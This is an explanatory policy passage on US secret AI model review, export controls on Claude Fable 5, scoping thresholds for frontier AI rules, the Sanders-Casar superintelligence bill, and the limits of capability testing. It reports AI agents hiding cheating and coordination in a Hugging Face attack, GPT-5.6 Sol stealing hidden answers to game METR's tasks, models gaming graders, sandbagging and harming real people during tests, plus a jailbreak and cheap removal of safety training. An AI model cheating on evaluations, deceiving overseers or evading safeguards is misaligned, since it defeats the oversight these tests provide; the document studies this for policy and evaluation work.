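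The text had apparently still not been published by 4 December. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, and on 1 September sued four agencies to speed up the reply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the White House had not released it. A few days later the White House science office handed over 132 pages of records, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

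### What happened to Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It was a version of a more powerful model, Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models and barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using them. According to Tom's Hardware, this included Anthropic's foreign employees.

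The government's directive covered only foreigners, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone.

The government worried that a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, might let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. A report from Amazon had described the technique. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic also argued that releases of new models would essentially stop if the government held the whole industry to this standard (Fortune, 2026). This objection is fair, because determined testers can usually find some way around a model's safeguards.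 But it doesn't show that this jailbreak was harmless, and outsiders can't judge whether it was without knowing the government's reasons.

In late June the government let a limited group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. This was the first known case of export controls being used to restrict access to an AI model. None of this went through the review scheme, which was still being set up.

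Anthropic had received an order, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described a request to OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to release the model only to customers the government had approved. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware claimed that Washington had cautioned the company against releasing it without approval. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". At a briefing that week, OpenAI executives said the voluntary framework did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

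Quartz (2026) reported that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 about as capable as Mythos 5. So the government treated two comparable models differently within one month, and published no rule explaining why.

GPT-6 Astra went through the voluntary review. Altman called it a "productive process" in early September, shortly before the model's release, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). His comment is good evidence that the review took place. It is weak evidence that the review worked well, because he was in North Carolina for an interview with Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the Fable 5 directive, and was unlikely to complain. It is not publicly known whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the government had it, or what the reviewers found.

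### CAISI's agreements and the Fable 5 safeguards

CAISI also has access to unreleased models through its own agreements with developers, which it began making before the order. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By October NIST had renamed the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

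CAISI helped end the Fable 5 suspension. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that checks requests and blocks the ones it recognises as dangerous, to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic's system passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. CAISI's researchers then tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards.

Anthropic told reporters that the new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to CMOtech. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%. The gap matters more than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would be

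1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failed attempts and companies can ban accounts that keep trying. Still, a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts could be strong or fairly weak, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets.

The company also reported that the classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. People who use the model to fix software, the group the June order was supposed to help, would notice this most.

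Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear whether they meant the old version as well as the new one. If they did, one part of the Commerce Department praised safeguards that another part had just treated as a threat to national security. Both the percentage and CAISI's verdict are hard to rely on because they come from Anthropic, the company under examination. They also concern only one safeguard against one technique, so we can learn little from them about what else Fable 5 can do.

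### Secret questions and secret rules

Keeping the benchmark's tasks secret helps prevent developers from training models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the score partly a measure of memory. NIST also withholds test material. In July 2026 it launched a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which developers cannot see.

Developers normally want high scores, but a high score on this benchmark brings a government review. A company that wanted to avoid review could train its model to do badly on the tasks it expected, which is much harder when it doesn't know what they are. The tasks might also be useful to foreign intelligence services, because they would show which kinds of attack the NSA considers feasible.

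Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders cannot find its mistakes. A task may be broken, or the testers may use the model so poorly that it looks weaker than it is. A carmaker can check a disputed result using NHTSA's published method, but an AI company that disagreed with the NSA director could not do the same. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which may help, but the agencies decide what is appropriate. Letting outside experts with security clearances examine the benchmark would solve much of this problem without making the tasks public.

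Keeping the framework itself secret is much harder to justify. Knowing how long the government may hold a model or how it picks trusted partners would not help anyone cheat on a test or break into a power station. Protect Democracy has asked only for this kind of material, not the classified benchmark. The administration has offered little explanation, and the White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. The administration may want to keep the terms easy to change while it learns what works, which would be sensible, but it could publish a draft and still revise it.

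Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) presents one side of a lawsuit, so it is selective. Its best argument concerns the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and two independent evaluators published detailed reports on the attack within about six weeks. Other companies and researchers are now working to prevent another, but they cannot find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of behaviour. The order alone suggests that it doesn't, since the benchmark measures how well a model can hack, not whether it hacks without being asked.

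The complaint is also convincing about how trusted partners are chosen. Early access to the best model is worth a lot of money. If nobody knows the criteria, a company that the government turns down cannot tell whether it was rejected for poor security or for its connections.

Critics of the secrecy include both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook known only to the tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to review models openly.

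Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that only large companies have read the rules. According to Semafor, people in the industry worry that firms the White House did not brief may stay out because they don't know what they would be joining. That would hurt the firms and also weaken the scheme, because a voluntary review covers only the models that companies submit.

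### How voluntary the review is

No company is legally required to submit a model, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in form", and the government's treatment of Anthropic shows why a company might hesitate to refuse.

By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5* reports that the designation requires defence contractors to certify that they will not use the company's Claude models. Anthropic sued to reverse the designation, and the case was still pending in June.

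While the Pentagon was warning its suppliers against Anthropic, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos, the company's best model. This makes it hard to believe that the label reflected only a technical judgement about security, although an intelligence agency might well want to study something its department distrusts.

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies for "holding red lines" on the use of their technology. It doesn't name a company there, but the description fits Anthropic. That dispute was about how the government could use a model it had bought, not about Anthropic declining a review. If the accusation is right, it shows that the government is willing to use its power as a customer against an AI company, but not that it would do so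 over the review scheme.

The events of June are better evidence of how voluntary early access is. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic offered the government expanded early access to its models as part of ending the controls. The June order asks companies to volunteer this access. Anthropic's competitors will have noticed that it made the offer to get its main product back on sale, which is not volunteering in the usual sense.

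According to Axios, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the Fable 5 suspension, so fear of a similar suspension cannot fully explain its cooperation. A developer may have its own reasons to want a review. The government is a large customer, its experts may find a problem before criminals do, and a release that officials have already reviewed is easier to defend.

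Some pressure may be desirable, because a review that every company could ignore without consequence would probably miss the models that most need it. But this pressure comes without rules. A licensing law would normally specify what a company had to show, how long the decision could take and where to appeal. Anthropic had 90 minutes and says it received no detailed written explanation. In that respect, the informal system can be harder on a company than the licensing that section 3(c) rules out, which is close to Thierer's complaint.

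The pressure also works only on companies that need something from Washington. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that".

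## How a standard decides which systems it covers

An AI developer has to ask the government whether its new model is a covered frontier model, while a carmaker can work out for itself whether the brake standard applies to a vehicle. A public standard for AI would need criteria that developers can apply themselves. Lawmakers and companies have tried four main kinds: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's size, what the model can do in tests, and a definition in words.

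### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The frontier AI laws of California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

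A developer can estimate the number before training starts, which is a big advantage. For most language models a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

The number of operations used to train a model is roughly six times the number of parameters it uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both figures for V3, the model on which it built its reasoning model R1: 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which is consistent because R1 needed some further training. But outsiders can only do this calculation if the developer publishes the inputs, and the leading American companies mostly keep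 them secret. A regulator would have to inspect their records or estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, as Scher and colleagues admit. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose low limits because they think setting a limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws, and it would have stopped both R1 and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

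Any fixed number also goes out of date. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the amount falls threefold a year. After three years it has fallen by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), and a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes

10²⁶ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

A model with that capability would then fall below both the American and European thresholds, although it would be just as dangerous as before.

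Threefold is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. The choice makes a large difference after three years:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What 10²⁶ operations becomes after three years |
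|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Halving every 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | Worked example above | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5.3-fold | Halving every 5 months | 6.8 × 10²³ |

The rate may now be higher than these older estimates. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, so a regulator who counted only training operations would have missed it.

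The threshold doesn't count compute used while a model is running. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and usually does better with more of them. Users can also run many copies at once and keep the best result. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes, so a thousand copies writing 10 million tokens each would use about 2 × 10²¹ operations. None of those operations count towards the threshold, even if the copies together can do something that one copy with a short time limit could not. Lawmakers could add run-time compute to the total, but a developer doesn't know before release how much its customers will use.

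Training compute is therefore a poor measure of danger, but it is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, as long as someone can change the threshold. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose another definition, which Congress would have to approve, according to Congress Docket. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year and Congress takes a year to vote, a threshold that was right when proposed will be three times too high when it takes effect.

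### The developer's size

California and New York reserve their strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Accountants can check revenue, and companies know well in advance when they are getting close to the threshold. It is meant to spare start-ups paperwork they can't afford.

However, a company's revenue is a poor guide to what its models can do. The training run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations in the example above would take about 2.6 million chip-hours and cost around $5 million, if a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments would add a lot, but a company with revenue far below $500 million could still pay for it. Three years earlier, the same capability would have cost about $140 million in chip time. A new laboratory with rich investors may be able to pay for such runs without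 any revenue.

A company's size is a reasonable guide to how much reporting it can handle, but a poor basis for deciding whether someone should test its model.

### Measured capability

Measuring the dangerous ability itself seems more sensible. The large developers do this in their own safety policies, which promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. Outsiders can check the result only if the company gives them access to the model, preferably without the safeguards that would make it refuse dangerous requests. They would also have to agree on what the levels mean.

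The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and use of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

There are also two ways for a model to qualify as Critical. The first is that, with tools, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and turn them into working attacks of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems and without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI has treated one model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical.

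Two competent testers could disagree about whether a model reaches High. One might set up a company network with up-to-date software and nobody watching it, while the other adds a security team that responds to alarms. Both networks are "reasonably hardened", but a model might get into the first and fail at the second. Parts of Critical are easier to judge, since testers can see whether a person helped. But they would still have to settle how many systems count as "many". They also can't test a model on real power grids, so they need replicas, which may be easier or harder to attack than the originals.

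Anthropic defines two levels of model capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, do the same with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

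No responsible tester will let people build the weapon, so both levels depend on substitutes such as written questions, expert judgement and laboratory work with harmless materials. CB-1 is easier to apply consistently. Testers can recruit science graduates, give half of them the model, and compare the two groups on a harmless task of similar difficulty. They would still have to agree on how large a difference is "significant" and whether the other half may use a search engine or last year's model. The second choice matters a lot because a new model looks less dangerous if the comparison group already has a good one.

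For CB-2, testers have to predict how much damage a team they can't observe would do with a weapon that doesn't exist. I expect two laboratories to agree on CB-2 only for models that are obviously very weak or very strong.

A numerical threshold can still leave room for disagreement about whether it has been met, as another Anthropic threshold shows. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold from the company's July 2026 policy. It is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains the increase. In early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, read METR's report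 that week and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

METR's figure of 1.9 is just short of two, which seems to favour Anthropic. But Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already speeding up the work then, the increase over the rate before AI helped much would be larger than 1.9. However, METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns overall progress, which may be slower. Cotra's reading seems slightly better to me because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, but the wording allows both. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it, so it doesn't have to adopt an outsider's reading, even a better one.

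### A definition in words

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The ban they propose needs a definition of superintelligence that works in criminal law. The bill's definition has two branches, and it would be illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either one.

The first branch changed during those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The first wording describes something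 close to artificial general intelligence. The second is nearer to what researchers mean by superintelligence, but it still sets a lower bar, because a system would only have to exceed people slightly in most domains rather than far exceed them in nearly all.

Whether any existing system meets this branch depends on the people and tasks chosen for comparison. The best models of 2026 probably do better than a typical adult at most tasks that fit into a written exam. They mostly fall short of specialists in each field, although Claude models have produced new results in cryptography. AI research is a useful test because companies have worked so hard to automate it. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November by the British government's AI Security Institute describes AI agents that write code and run experiments while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

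A prosecutor could make a decent case against current models under the early wording and a weaker one under the later wording. Under either wording, experts would argue before the jury about what counts as a domain. Michael Kratsios will face the same problem if he ties his statutory definition of Super Intelligence to human abilities.

The second branch covers systems capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The early summary also included "undermining" the government, which could have covered a model that writes effective propaganda.

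There is no good evidence that any present system could overthrow a government. The July attack on Hugging Face is probably the closest thing to a warning. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Deceit, coordination and hacking would all be useful for a takeover. But overthrowing a government would be far harder than breaking into one company, because the government's armed forces don't run on that company's servers.

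Nobody can directly test whether a model could disempower humanity. The answer also depends on things outside the model, such as how many copies are running and how well people have defended their networks, so a model that could not do it this year might be able to later without being changed. In practice, regulators would therefore have to look for warning signs.

Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to banning existing AI in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, there are six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include deceiving people, modifying the system's own functions, bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, and helping design nuclear, chemical or biological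 weapons.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in an opinion piece that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models. The bill's sponsors state in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is hard to answer because the bill adds "or greatly accelerate" to "automate", and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If the bill said only "automate", one could reply that the word means automating the whole process, which no company has done. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the main stages of training entirely by itself.

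The trait of deceiving people is even looser. Any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one, so this trait would not separate dangerous models from harmless ones unless the regulator required something more, such as a model deceiving its own operators unprompted.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The bill uses the phrase only once and does not define it. That is a serious gap because developers use the phrase for anything from any AI feedback on the next model to fully autonomous work, as CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the same article that people have for years used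 older models to write code for newer ones.

If the bill's ban covers present models, the word "superintelligence" in its title misdescribes it, and legislators who think they are voting against a future machine would also be voting against products on sale today. Sanders wants to "hit the brakes", and someone who wants to stop frontier development now may not object to a ban that broad.

### The bill's pause, agency and penalties

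For the pause, Sanders and Casar returned to counting operations. It would start immediately and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If Congress never funded the department properly, the pause could last for years without another vote, though the bill's supporters may see it as temporary.

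After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, Roll Call reports. The department would be a cabinet-level agency with a board of scientific advisers. Its staff would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities and oversee the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

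People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

Penalties this heavy need a clear threshold. Reason notes that criminal liability extends to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that tested carefully and made an honest mistake would have a defence. But nobody could tell that developer in advance how much acceleration of research counts as "great", and a cautious lawyer would advise it to stop well short of anything the bill was probably meant to prohibit. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely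 to pass the Republican Congress of the time. In November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which would need the missing definition even more.

### Open-weight models

Most scoping rules assume that a developer keeps control of its model, but the developer of an open-weight model loses that control because anyone can copy or retrain the published weights. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safeguards from a Meta model for less than $200.

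A compute threshold doesn't capture such changes. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A person could remove every safeguard with a tiny fraction of that compute.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, covers open-weight models, which the federal review does not. It counts publishing an open-source model as deploying it. This puts the duty at the right time, because the government can still tell the developer to wait before publication, and no order to the developer would be useful afterwards.

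The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would not cover some open-weight models that its ban could still reach, such as R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which are both under 10²⁵ operations. If a court found that either had a precursor trait, the ban on possession would seem to apply to everyone with a copy on a laptop. The early summary's phrase about systems that someone could easily modify was a sensible attempt to deal with retraining, but a model may be easy for a specialist with a new technique to modify and impossible for everyone else, and the technique may appear a year after the model's release.

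### Models used only inside a company

Many rules apply only when a company releases a model. The 2025 Senate bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, so internal use doesn't count. The EU's AI Act generally applies when a company puts a model on the market, and it excludes some models used only for internal processes. California's law also ties deployment to outside users, but it requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

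Applying a standard only when a model is publicly released made sense when companies released models soon after finishing them and customers were the main users. But the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model. Developers also have good reason to keep their best research models private, and Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated "almost entirely behind closed doors". If the worry is that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI, a rule that applies only at public release may take effect one or two model generations too late.

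Sanders and Casar's bill bans internal deployment as well as external, which is one of its better parts. A standard with a less drastic aim could also cover internal systems if its duties began at the first internal use, or at the start of a large training run. Rules on internal use are harder to enforce, because customers and outside researchers can't notice a problem in a model they have never seen.

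A group that includes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed putting auditors inside the companies. The group also wants developers to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast capabilities are growing, how they divide their research spending, and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). A regulator would learn more about an unreleased model from these figures than from its training compute. Companies would first have to agree on how to count them, since the share of research done by AI is as open to interpretation as the word "automate".

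## Why capability tests give uncertain answers

A threshold for a dangerous capability is useful only if tests can show whether a model has crossed it, and no test shows this directly. Testers choose tasks that resemble a harm they fear, try to bring out the model's full ability on those tasks (elicitation), and score the attempts. They then infer from the scores whether the model could cause the real harm. An error at any of these steps can make the model seem more or less dangerous than it is.

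### Practice networks

One fear is that a model could break into a company without human help. To test this safely, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation networks called cyber ranges. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, presents the model as a step up from its predecessors.

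AISI acknowledges that the range is small and undefended, and that the attacker starts with a foothold inside. So the result supports the claim that the model can sometimes take over a small, undefended network after someone else has gained access, but not the claim that it can hack a bank. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), which borrows its ideas from psychological testing, recommends that evaluators write down the exact claim first and then ask what evidence would connect the score to it. Headlines such as "AI takes over corporate network" are usually written without this step.

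AISI's newest cyber range is much closer to the harm people fear. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

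Even this range differs from a real company in ways that helped the models. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected systems directly, although AISI had intended them to break into the outer ones first. Other differences held the models back. AISI didn't give them a human guide, and it thinks better tools or bigger budgets could improve the results.

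The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI wants its findings read as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the simulated network used in the test, since more effort could only help the models there. It is less clearly right for real companies, where a good security team might have removed the models from the network on the first day. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes this point in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but adds that many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

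A standard could settle much of this in advance by specifying the attacker's starting access, the defences that must be running and an outside check of the range for accidental shortcuts. But writing one particular range into the standard would be a mistake. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A range that strong models always solve can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is. The 70-metre stopping distance for cars has lasted for decades, but an AI standard needs a procedure for replacing its tests.

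### How hard the testers try

A model's score on the same tasks can vary widely with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, but the harness has the same effect on tests that do.

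ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

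The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, far above its best score in the standard harness. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Both scores are valid, but for different purposes. The standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the other is better for finding out what the model can do with good equipment. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the other harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still an enormous improvement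 over 7.8%.

For dangerous capabilities, the stronger harness matters more because a capable attacker will build one. But a developer has little reason to look for one if a higher score could cross a threshold that triggers burdensome requirements, so a low score from its own tests shows little about what the model can do. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which no harness can fix.

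A standard should require results from both a common test harness and the developer's best one, and give an independent team a stated amount of time and money to try to beat those results. It could also require scores at several levels of effort. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers haven't found the model's limit and shouldn't claim they have.

The standard would also have to cover later versions, because a test result applies only to the model version and harness tested, and developers often change both. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range that no model had solved before.

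Realistic tests can also cause harm. AISI used to give agents internet access during some cyber tests because attackers have it, until agents in a few runs used it against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls AISI introduced afterwards. These controls are sensible, but a model tested without the internet may look weaker than it would be if a criminal used it with internet access.

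### Scoring and cheating

METR's report of 26 June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that scoring can go badly wrong, even though a computer can check whether a program works.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the point where it crosses 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol made this difficult by cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR counted such attempts, as METR (2026) explains:

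| How METR counts cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is over five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR has few long tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks. METR put an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

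METR considers none of the three numbers robust. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a shortcut that may not be available in real work. Finding holes in the test environment also shows some skill at hacking, which is a concern in itself.

If a standard had required stricter controls above a horizon of 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have needed them under two of the rules for handling cheating but not under METR's usual one. METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion seems reasonable, but the independent measurement did little to support it. A standard could require testers to choose the rule for cheating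 before they see the results, report results under the alternatives, and use enough tasks longer than the threshold.

METR's experience isn't unusual. NIST reports that some models in CAISI's own tests searched the internet for solutions to hacking exercises, or crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. It divides the problem into "solution contamination", where the model gets access to the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Catching either requires reading the transcripts, but these can be very long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour, so NIST recommends that evaluators search them with AI tools. Relying on these tools is probably unavoidable, though they will also make mistakes.

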